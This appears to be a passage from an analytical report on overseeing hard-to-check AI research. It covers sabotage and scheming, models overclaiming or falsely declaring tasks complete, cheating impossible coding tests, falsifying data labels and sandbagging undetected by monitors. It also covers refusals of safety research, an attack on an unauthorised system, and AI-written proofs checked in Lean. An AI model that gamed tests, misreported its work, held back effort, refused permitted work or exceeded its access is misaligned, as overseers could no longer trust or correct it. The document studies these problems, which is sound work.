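A count also works better against some kinds of sabotage than others. *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) notes that Anthropic, in listing ways that sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 might lead to a catastrophe, separates "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research from "targeted sabotage" of it. A system that held back effort a little at a time would have to do so across many tasks to cause much harm, and a count needs many tasks to work. Targeted sabotage might involve only a few pieces of work, so the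 overseer would have to examine those pieces directly.

A saboteur also gains less from steering if overseers discount uncertified work, as they should under Bayes' rule when their checker can confirm most correct work of that kind. A planted error does no harm if nobody acts on the result. But a saboteur that only wants to delay safety research succeeds when the laboratory sets the work aside. The laboratory also can't set all such work aside. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether an advanced system is safe, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and seeing what happened. Somebody has to judge how much the indirect tests show, and that judgement is itself work that cannot be checked.

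A saboteur must also foresee which results will matter. An error in a study that nobody builds on accomplishes nothing and could still be discovered. To choose its targets well, the system would need to know what the laboratory plans to do and what other researchers are likely to find. Errors that come from training can turn up wherever reviewers are weak, without the system having to predict which results will matter.

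However, the way the research is organised could make this foresight easier. Bowkis and colleagues discuss asking an AI agent to pick a few key papers for a safety assessment, so that people don't have to combine hundreds of results. They object that the laboratory would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers are important. A scheming agent would not have to guess which results people will use, because it would be choosing them.

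The strategic argument also applies only to a system that schemes. Carlsmith thinks scheming requires long-term goals, the ability to plan and an understanding of one's own situation, and he doubts that every AI system doing safety research needs all three. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were actively scheming. Deliberate steering across a system's everyday work therefore looks like a poor strategy, and perhaps an unlikely one. The more serious possibility is a scheming system with influence over a few decisive judgments that nobody can check.

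### Error or sabotage?

Researchers disagree about whether unintended error or deliberate sabotage is the larger danger. Wentworth argues for error. In the scenario he considers most typical, a laboratory builds an AI system of roughly human ability and asks it how to safely build a *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than people. The first system delivers "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. The laboratory can't test the proposal without building the superintelligence, so it believes it has a solution and goes ahead. Wentworth accepts 2 to 20 per cent as a sensible range for the chance that early systems of roughly human ability scheme successfully, but he thinks most of the risk lies elsewhere.

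Wentworth's essay criticized *AI control*, a field that looks for safeguards that would hold even if a system were trying to subvert them. Buck Shlegeris, one of the field's main proponents, replied that the essay accurately described the limits of control research but gave no good reason to devote less than about a fifth of safety research to it. He thought that preventing early systems from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a massive scale, was valuable on almost any view of the future. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their disagreement but had not debated it. He expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

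Bowkis and colleagues' emphasis is sometimes closer to Wentworth's, but they don't rank the dangers. They call research sabotage important but leave it out of their argument. Their institute also studies sabotage. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues test whether four Claude models would undermine safety research or refuse to help with it.

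Carlsmith takes both dangers seriously but considers sabotage worse in any given case. A saboteur specifically aims to undermine safety work, so missing a flaw it planted will generally do more harm than missing an honest error. If people had to use systems that might be scheming, he would be more hopeful about experimental work than conceptual work, because people have better ways to evaluate experiments.

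Greenblatt thinks the faulty training that he blames for overclaiming could eventually produce scheming too. Companies keep the training methods whose models behave well in use. If the grading can be gamed, this selects for models that game it during training but don't show the habit to customers. A schemer fits this description, because it can serve a long-term aim by scoring well in training and looking trustworthy everywhere else. Greenblatt notes that other kinds of model fit it too, so this selection may not produce scheming. A company that removed only the visible overclaiming could not tell from the improvement alone which kind of model it had selected.

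## What do current AI systems do when their work is hard to check?

People who give AI systems long, difficult tasks have already received unfinished work that looks finished. Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research describes many examples, mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It reflects one researcher's experience, along with what others told him. He warns that his use of the models was unusual, because he often left them to work alone on very large tasks that no program could grade. He expects much less trouble when a person works closely with a model on ordinary programming. Developers and outside evaluators have since measured some of the same behavior, mostly on narrower tasks.

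### One researcher's account

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model described keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice to stay compatible with older code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't.

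Greenblatt found such admissions typical. When he asked a model whether it had followed all its instructions, it usually said at once that it had not. Another model built a set of test questions and accidentally included part of the reasoning needed to answer them. When he asked to see some of the data, it showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problem, but when he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw. The model could recognise the flaw, but it may not have noticed it before he asked. Questions like this can also mislead a model. After he told one model to look for issues, it kept asking him where the issue was, when there wasn't one.

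As part of the same pattern, the models often claimed that a result was impossible, or that some fundamental obstacle stood in the way, when it was difficult but probably achievable. Greenblatt accepts that some failures were outside the models' control. But he almost never saw a model report that it had finished the work and might have got part of it wrong. If a model reports only success or outside obstacles, its overseer doesn't learn which parts of the work need a closer look.

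The models also relabelled gaps instead of filling them, for example by moving skipped parts of a task to "future work". When somebody pointed out that an experiment did not do what Greenblatt had asked for, the model often kept it and gave it a new purpose, such as serving as a control. He tried to stop this with a checklist and with software that did not let the model finish until it declared that it had completed the task and the whole checklist. The model sometimes made this declaration when it was false. Greenblatt calls that clearly a lie, but he also says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way. Both remarks can be true if a model can make a required declaration without planning to deceive.

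Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed the model's misleading write-up too. Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them what kind of cheating to look for, though a few still missed it. When a model recruited its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. Greenblatt also found that reviewers' ratings could track real progress surprisingly poorly, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. An overseer who keeps the highest-rated of several attempts may therefore keep the most misleading one.

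In one project, several copies of a model worked separately on raising a score, and Greenblatt asked another model to describe and combine their methods. The second model did not make clear that one method scored high because of blatant cheating, so he wasted time having the model merge and tune the methods. When he asked about cheating, it told him immediately.

The models' quick admissions fit Greenblatt's view that their behavior isn't coherent sabotage. A saboteur would have reason to keep denying the problem, although one that expected to get caught might also admit it. Greenblatt suspects the behavior comes from a jumble of habits combined with something like motivated reasoning. He says he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, but that traits which go together in people need not go together in AI systems.

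Greenblatt estimated about a 70 per cent chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45 per cent chance that it would be virtually gone. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. Both estimates are for tasks that are as hard to check as his were, and as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If a new model behaves well on his old tasks because it finds them easy, that would not confirm his forecasts.

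### Tasks that nobody can complete

Developers can measure some of this behavior by setting *impossible tasks*. For example, a developer might ask a model to write a function that passes a set of tests, two of which require different answers for the same input. No honest solution exists, so the model should say so. If all the tests pass, the model must have cheated, perhaps by editing the tests, and the developer can be sure of this without judging the quality of the code.

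Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results from system cards, the reports companies publish about their testing of new models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29 per cent of samples. Anthropic counted attempts to cheat, while OpenAI counted false claims of success. A model can do either without the other, so the figures don't show which model is more honest.

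According to the website All Things How, Opus 4.6 also cheated 45 per cent of the time by default. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rate to 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.7. The newer model was therefore much better at obeying the instruction but no less likely to cheat without it. Greenblatt reports that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, cheated about 20 per cent of the time when clearly told not to, though his figure may come from a different set of tasks.

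Opus 4.7 cheated less when told not to, which suggests that failing to recognise impossible tasks wasn't the only reason it cheated. It may have assumed that the user wanted the tests to pass by any means, or its training may have rewarded passing them, and neither explanation requires a hidden goal.

A test made up only of impossible tasks can't detect false claims of impossibility. A model that called every difficult task impossible would get a perfect score, even though Greenblatt complained about such false claims. A better test would mix possible and impossible tasks. Suppose a model faces 50 of each. It correctly reports that 45 of the impossible tasks are impossible, but it says the same about 20 of the possible ones. It has been honest about 90 per cent of the impossible tasks, but 20 of its 65 claims of impossibility, or 31 per cent, are false. An overseer who is told that a task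 is impossible needs to know how often such claims are false.

These rates also come from coding, where the developer knows what the right response is. Bowkis and colleagues see them as the extreme end of a tendency that appears to get worse as tasks get harder. Nobody can calculate an equivalent rate for hard-to-supervise research, because there is no reliable way to tell which reports are false.

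### Newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements in Astra, released in September, over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to elicit dishonesty and counted misleading final reports, such as those describing checks the model never ran. At the highest effort setting, Sol produced misleading reports four times as often as Astra. In another test, the model needed a search tool that was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

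OpenAI's text gives these comparisons as ratios, which don't show how often Astra still misleads. A ratio of four could mean 40 per cent against 10, or 4 per cent against 1. OpenAI also warns that the rates in the coding test do not reflect normal use.

The closest test to an impossible task was a set of hacking problems that OpenAI chose for their extreme difficulty. In each problem, the model had to retrieve a secret string from a target it was authorised to attack. OpenAI planted a second string in the surrounding test equipment, which the model could reach only by attacking a system it had no permission to touch. At the highest effort setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48 per cent for Sol and zero for Astra, so Sol's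 figure seems to depend on how the company ran or counted the test.

Astra's result of zero is impressive, but its written reasoning on these problems often included speculation about how OpenAI might be testing it, particularly whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work. The same doubt applies to any impossible task, because a capable model may infer its purpose.

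OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, had each model write a new final turn, and used another AI system to flag bad behavior. The share of tasks with milder flags, which cover faults such as overclaiming success and overstating confidence, fell from 19.46 per cent for Sol to 13.62 per cent for Astra, a drop of 30 per cent. The drops in the two deception tests were 75 and 90 per cent. Overclaiming alone may have fallen by more than 30 per cent, since the milder flags also cover many other faults. Even so, results on specially chosen tasks may exaggerate how much everyday work has improved.

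Greenblatt was not reassured, and the publication Transformer quoted him in September as saying that a fall in specific bad behaviours from high rates to nearly zero looks like "whack-a-mole", with the underlying drives left in place. OpenAI can reply that it did not create training exercises to target the hacking test, although its training penalises cheating in general. It built some of its other tests only after Astra's training was complete. Good results on these tests are some evidence that Astra learned more than to avoid specific forbidden acts.

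In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concluded that the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties". That could be true even if an old tendency to overclaim persisted.

About half of the year covered by Greenblatt's forecasts has now passed. The OpenAI results are consistent with the reduction he thought likely. However, they concern another company's models, and most come from tasks where someone can recognise a false report. They provide little evidence about tasks on which experts disagree, where he expected the problem to last.

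### Looking for sabotage of safety research

Outside evaluators have also looked for sabotage of research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5, each as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulation, playing the user and inventing the output of every command.

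In each scenario, the assistant had to help change, improve or monitor an AI model. The research was sometimes for safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report people to the authorities without good reason, and sometimes for ordinary purposes, such as improving performance in mathematics. The work could involve writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor. Souly and colleagues also varied whether the assistant was working on itself or on another model, and whether it had a user to talk to.

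Every scenario gave the assistant ways to do the job badly on purpose, which would generally leave the other model less changed or closer to the assistant's own values. Nobody told the assistant to do this, but in the main scenarios the model running the simulation had instructions to make the assistant believe the task was against its interests.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs, and people read some of these and judged all the ones they read to be false alarms. In most of them, the model had given reasonable grounds for a less than ideal choice. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario, but they can't completely rule out sabotage. They had trouble tuning the grader because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on. The study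 would have missed any planted flaw that was too subtle for the grader to flag.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help with safety research, while Opus 4.1 refused much less and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. In some refusals, the model objected to the purpose of the research, arguing for example that self-preservation was sometimes legitimate. In others, it said that it should not help to train itself without human oversight. Outside the simulation, Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text for the study itself, saying that it did not want to assist research involving deception.

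An overseer can at least see a refusal and give the task to someone else. But when the same two models worked without a user, they often called the tool that signals a finished task before attempting the task. A laboratory that counted only those signals would record unattempted tasks as done. After two or three automatic reminders, the models sometimes did the task.

The absence of sabotage would be weaker evidence of good behaviour if the models behaved well because they recognised the test. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one, because the team could not read its reasoning.

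Souly and colleagues made the simulation closely resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When they ran everyday tasks through it and asked models to tell the results from records of real use, the best model was right only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to spot because the tasks were unusually sensitive, and more realistic software can't remove that clue. But if a model always treats sensitive safety research as a possible test, it will do so during real research too, so its behavior in the simulation may still be a fair guide to its behavior in real use.

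The institute later tested Astra for unprompted sabotage of safety research and found no sabotage and very few refusals. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found misconduct in a simulated study of AI welfare, where Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human. Finding no sabotage in one set of scenarios therefore doesn't rule out misconduct in another.

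When Apollo explained in the prompt how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. At the earlier rate we would expect about 34 cases, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The explanation may have removed a motive for falsifying data, or simply made the model more careful. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high effort setting and in 50.6 per cent at the highest.

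### How much of this is deliberate?

Developers' tests have found false reports of the kind Greenblatt describes, which is good evidence that models overclaim. It is much harder to establish whether a model ever overclaims as part of a plan, or whether a model that performs poorly is deliberately underperforming.

Researchers can create situations in which models conceal things. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo tested for *covert actions*, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task, and found them in models from several companies, including OpenAI's o3. Further training cut o3's rate from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but o3 could sometimes detect that it was in a test, so some of the improvement may appear only when it detects one.

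Astra can also sandbag undetected when instructed to, even when a monitor is looking specifically for sandbagging. This doesn't show that it is inclined to sandbag. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging or sabotaging itself on safety tasks it disliked. This is an informed suspicion rather than a measurement.

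The ability to sandbag undetected still matters, because it makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of sandbagging and raises no false alarms. If it flags nothing on a given task, the odds that the model sandbagged fall by 80 per cent. If it catches only 10 per cent of sandbagging, the odds fall by only 10 per cent. OpenAI concedes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

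Overseers can seldom tell from a model's actions alone whether it was holding back, so they often read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. This can reveal a plan that the finished work does not. But OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol and has more control over what it writes. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about style or content in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

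OpenAI saw one effect of this on impossible coding tasks. When the models found a way round the rules, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary tidying of code. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate concealment. Astra might instead have learned to give a favourable account in everything it writes, much as Greenblatt's models did in their reports. If that habit extends to a model's reasoning, an overseer can't rely on the reasoning to tell whether the overclaiming is deliberate.

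## What happened when AI systems delivered proofs that people could not follow?

An overseer who can't rely on an AI system's account of its work might hope to do better in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof no matter how its author describes it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced three sets of results that tested this hope: a solution to a famous problem about fluids, a batch of 722 manuscripts, and a 1,147-page proof about the equations of particle physics. The models made some mistakes, and readers struggled to follow much of the work, but nobody has shown that a model planted a flaw or held back effort.

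OpenAI checked many of these proofs with a proof assistant called Lean. If a proof passes, the formal theorem is almost certainly true. But it may not be the theorem that was announced, because translating the announcement into Lean may have changed its meaning. A paper published alongside the Lean proof may also give a bad argument for a true theorem. People therefore still have to compare the formal theorem with the announced one and read the written argument.

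### A formal proof that did not match the paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the answer is yes, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official rules accept that version as a solution, but the result leaves open whether the same can happen without an outside force.

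About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof roughly 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as much less capable than the unreleased model, then produced and verified a Lean version in 17 hours. OpenAI published the Lean code and a written paper.

Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness, and Quanta Magazine reported that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result. That confidence is reasonable for the theorem but not for the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared passages of the paper with the corresponding Lean code and found that the two sometimes prove different things by different arguments.

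For their simplest example, Bastounis and colleagues wrote a bad proof of a true statement, that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that the product can't be negative because neither factor is. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and this product equals −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is below 1. The argument works with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), because a square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1.

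They gave the bad proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean so that it would pass the check. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation. Lean had now verified the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong. A reader who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check would believe that the curve crosses zero at 1 and only touches it at −1, when the reverse is true.

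The way people set the task causes this result, and no hidden goal is needed to explain it. The model revises its Lean proof until the program accepts it, and the program checks only whether the proof establishes the theorem. The model gets no reward for staying close to the original argument. If that argument is wrong, a faithful translation can't pass, so the model can succeed only by finding a different proof.

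A correct argument can also change when a model translates it into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a correct proof that a certain sum, computed from a symmetric table of numbers, is never negative. The written proof first converts the table to a simpler form, but the model's Lean version skipped that step and used the symmetry directly. Both proofs are correct, so a mismatch between a written proof and its Lean version doesn't by itself show that the written proof is wrong.

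### Four derivatives or five

One mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an equation in which a known function F determines an unknown one. The paper states a bound on the unknown function and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

The difference comes from how the two proofs split the functions into waves of different frequencies and show that the total contribution is finite. Each controlled derivative of F makes the high-frequency waves shrink by one more power of the frequency. Taking m derivatives of the unknown function uses up m of those powers, and solving the equation uses up one more. Starting from m + 4 therefore leaves three powers, and starting from m + 5 leaves four. The sum is over two dimensions, so it is finite as long as more than two powers are left, and either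 starting point works. But the paper's version requires less of F, so it is the stronger claim, and the Lean theorem doesn't establish it.

The other mismatch is in a bound on a term involving pressure. The Lean bound depends on a quantity absent from the paper's bound and is proved by a different argument. At one point the paper cites a published theorem, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact. A translator has a practical reason to make such changes, because a citation can't replace a proof in Lean.

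When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in these two passages, it found them in a little over three minutes per passage. This suggests that an overseer could use AI systems to look for mismatches as well as to write proofs. But the prompts named the passages and said that the researchers suspected a bad translation, and Greenblatt found that leading questions can mislead a model. The researchers still had to check both passages by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

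They say that the Lean code can't confirm the written proof, and that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper. They do not claim that it is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

OpenAI's reply is plausible, and it fits the company's description of the code as a formalisation of the paper's "results", which does not imply that the arguments match. But OpenAI thereby concedes the main point, because if there are two proofs, a computer has checked only one, and people are trying to read the other. Hales's team was in a similar position after formalising a revised proof.

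A reader who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean theorem, if it states the problem correctly. But a mathematician who reuses the bound with m + 4 derivatives in another proof would be relying on a step that the cited code does not confirm.

Turning mathematical prose into Lean faithfully means resolving its ambiguities, and Bastounis and colleagues also show that no computer program could do this for every possible text. In their analysis, it is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can solve in every case. This result rules out a program that could guarantee a faithful translation of whatever an AI system wrote, but it doesn't stop people from checking a particular translation, as the researchers did with these two passages.

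### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that those without a Lean proof might contain errors. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's repository, as cited in another Infobae article.

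The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying which assumptions and earlier results they relied on. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told the site that he was not surprised that one error affected three papers and that he suspected people would find more.

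Accounts differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, relaying *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. If OpenAI found the error itself, its checking works at least some of the time, although in this case it came a day late.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up about 2 per cent of the batch. That figure counts only what somebody had noticed by then, so it isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors that might be serious. He worried mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

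Bayes' rule supports his worry. If 5 of the 100 main results are wrong and the formal theorems match the announced ones, about 9 per cent of the 58 results without a Lean proof are wrong. OpenAI has said that it will keep adding Lean proofs. Once it has formalised 80 results, the same 5 will make up a quarter of the remaining 20, provided that somebody has tried to formalise all 100. A missing Lean proof would be much more informative if OpenAI published which formalisations it attempted and which of those failed.

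Townsend thought that OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have kept most of the doubtful work out of the first release, but it would also have held back correct results that other mathematicians could have begun to check. Releasing everything with a warning, as OpenAI did, leaves readers to sort the good results from the bad ones.

Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found just going through the list of abstracts, which filled about 40 pages, overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field of number theory. According to Infobae, he thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. The writing was uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had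 emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at did a better job of citing other people's work.

Unreadable writing isn't evidence that the mathematics is wrong, as Hales and Ferguson's manuscripts showed. But without a Lean proof, the only way to check an argument is for a reader to understand it, so in practice a proof that readers can't follow goes uncertified. The result is much the same for an overseer whether the argument is too deep to follow or just badly written, though rewriting it could show which is the case. OpenAI described its manuscripts as raw research data rather than finished papers, and promised clearer explanations in future releases.

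Several mathematicians also wondered who had chosen the questions. Some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that these mathematicians doubted anybody at OpenAI would have thought to ask them. They suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. A model that picks its own questions could steer its work away from checks. There is no sign that this one did, but readers could judge more easily if they saw the problems it failed to solve. There are thousands of these, and Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish them too.

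### When the formal theorem is too weak

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but mathematicians had never proved that the theory *exists*, meaning that it makes sense without approximations. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The second half is to prove that the theory has a *mass gap*, which means that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its models had proved existence. As Mint reported, the proof gives no insight into the mass gap.

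In the announcement, which the mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI said that its models wrote the proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. It had waited for the Lean version because the work was long and complex. The Lean code has around a million lines, about twice as many as Hales's formal proof, which took 20 work years. The two projects used different proof assistants, so their line counts are only roughly comparable. Even so, finishing in just over five weeks suggests that AI systems could greatly reduce the work needed for formalisation. As that work decreases, authors will have less excuse for leaving it out.

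Woit also mentions a rival claim by Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, who say they have an existence proof too, but only as tens of thousands of unchecked pages. Their proof may be correct, but without a certificate few people will ever be able to confirm it.

OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem in Lean matched the standard ones. If the proof has passed Lean's check, reviewers need to read only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on, not all million lines. But they have to check these carefully, because Lean can't detect whether a definition means something other than its name suggests.

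On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and released the Lean code. It later disclosed that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory (Douglas and colleagues, 25 November). Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests of their own, and the submission passed them.

A simpler case shows how a valid proof can establish too little. Suppose a programmer claims to have written a program that sorts lists, and proves that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Once somebody adds that requirement, the useless program fails and a real sorting program passes. Douglas and colleagues strengthened a much harder specification in a similar way,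 and OpenAI's construction met the stronger version. The original theorem was weaker than the construction justified, which looks more like an honest oversight than sabotage, since a saboteur would have little reason to understate sound work.

The committee succeeded because it knew the subject. Lean would have kept accepting the weak theorem. An overseer without that expertise might have taken the million lines of accepted code as proof that the announcement was true, and would have been relying on luck.

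### Did OpenAI prove what it announced?

When OpenAI announced its result, Woit complained that the company had not said what it meant by "existence". He suspected at first that the result might cover only a finite volume of space, which is much easier than the infinite space in the prize problem. He then noted that OpenAI did appear to claim the harder version, but he found it hard to see how anyone could prove that version without knowing enough about the theory to say whether it has a mass gap.

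After the committee released the code, Woit argued more specifically that OpenAI's proof is of a kind that the official description of the prize problem excludes, and that the company therefore can't claim half of the problem. Proofs like OpenAI's build approximate versions of a theory and refine them. A *compactness* argument shows that some of these approximations must settle down to a limit, but it may establish little about what the limit is like. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, every other term settles down to 0 and the remaining terms to 1, so you can know that a limit exists without knowing which one you have. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs that rely on such an argument unless the author also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the standard axioms.

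Jaffe himself sat on the committee, which judged that the model had completed the first half of the problem. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", according to Mint. Their opinions deserve weight, but praise for the proof is not a finding that it satisfies the exclusion clause, which the committee's statement of 25 November doesn't mention. Everyone involved could agree on every line of the Lean code and still disagree about whether the proof satisfies the clause, because the dispute is over how to interpret a paragraph of English. Because the code is public, specialists can at least list the properties of the limit that the formal theorem includes and compare them with that paragraph.

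OpenAI also announced existence proofs that look weaker, for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and for "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. Woit objects that the theory OpenAI constructed has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles such as the electron their mass. If he is right, OpenAI's description is misleading even if the mathematics is correct. The committee released this material before it had finished assessing it.

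### Who should see an unchecked proof?

For a month, the public could read OpenAI's announcement but not the written proof. According to Hindustan Times, the committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. OpenAI did publish the AI's output for two other results it announced the same day, so that experts could start working on it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians formed in September to advise on such releases, called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material.

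In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues defended the delay by arguing that their review had shown the value of checking before release. The review had uncovered both the weak theorem and a failure to properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. They said a short, fixed delay would let reviewers publish a result with an account of what it does and does not establish. They compared this to preprint servers, whose moderators hold submissions for a few days.

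The comparison is imperfect because a preprint server holds back the title and abstract along with the paper, whereas OpenAI had already announced what it had proved. The delay therefore kept other people from checking an unchecked claim that was already circulating, and Woit complained that it left a misleading announcement unchallenged. Outside readers might also have spotted the weak theorem, and probably sooner if there had been more of them. The committee's best argument is that many readers would have taken the first Lean theorem at face value, as they did with the Navier–Stokes paper.

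The committee eventually accepted that a group applying such a policy should not also set it. That day it released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed and with known problems noted, and said it would not delay any later releases before physicists had discussed the question openly.

That material includes the 1,147-page written proof. Mint quotes the committee members as having said earlier that they "do not claim to fully understand" it. Their approval therefore covers the formal theorem but not the written argument. By contrast, Hales's referees understood much of his argument but could not finish checking it.

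Some other groups had not waited for the text, and within hours of the release of the Lean code they were using AI agents to write explanations of the proof from it. Such an explanation may be easier to read than OpenAI's, but as Bastounis and colleagues had already pointed out, somebody has to check that it matches the code, which is as hard as checking the original translation. Even an accurate explanation of the Lean proof would not show whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, since the two proofs may use different arguments.

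## Can a debate between AI systems expose a flaw that nobody can locate?

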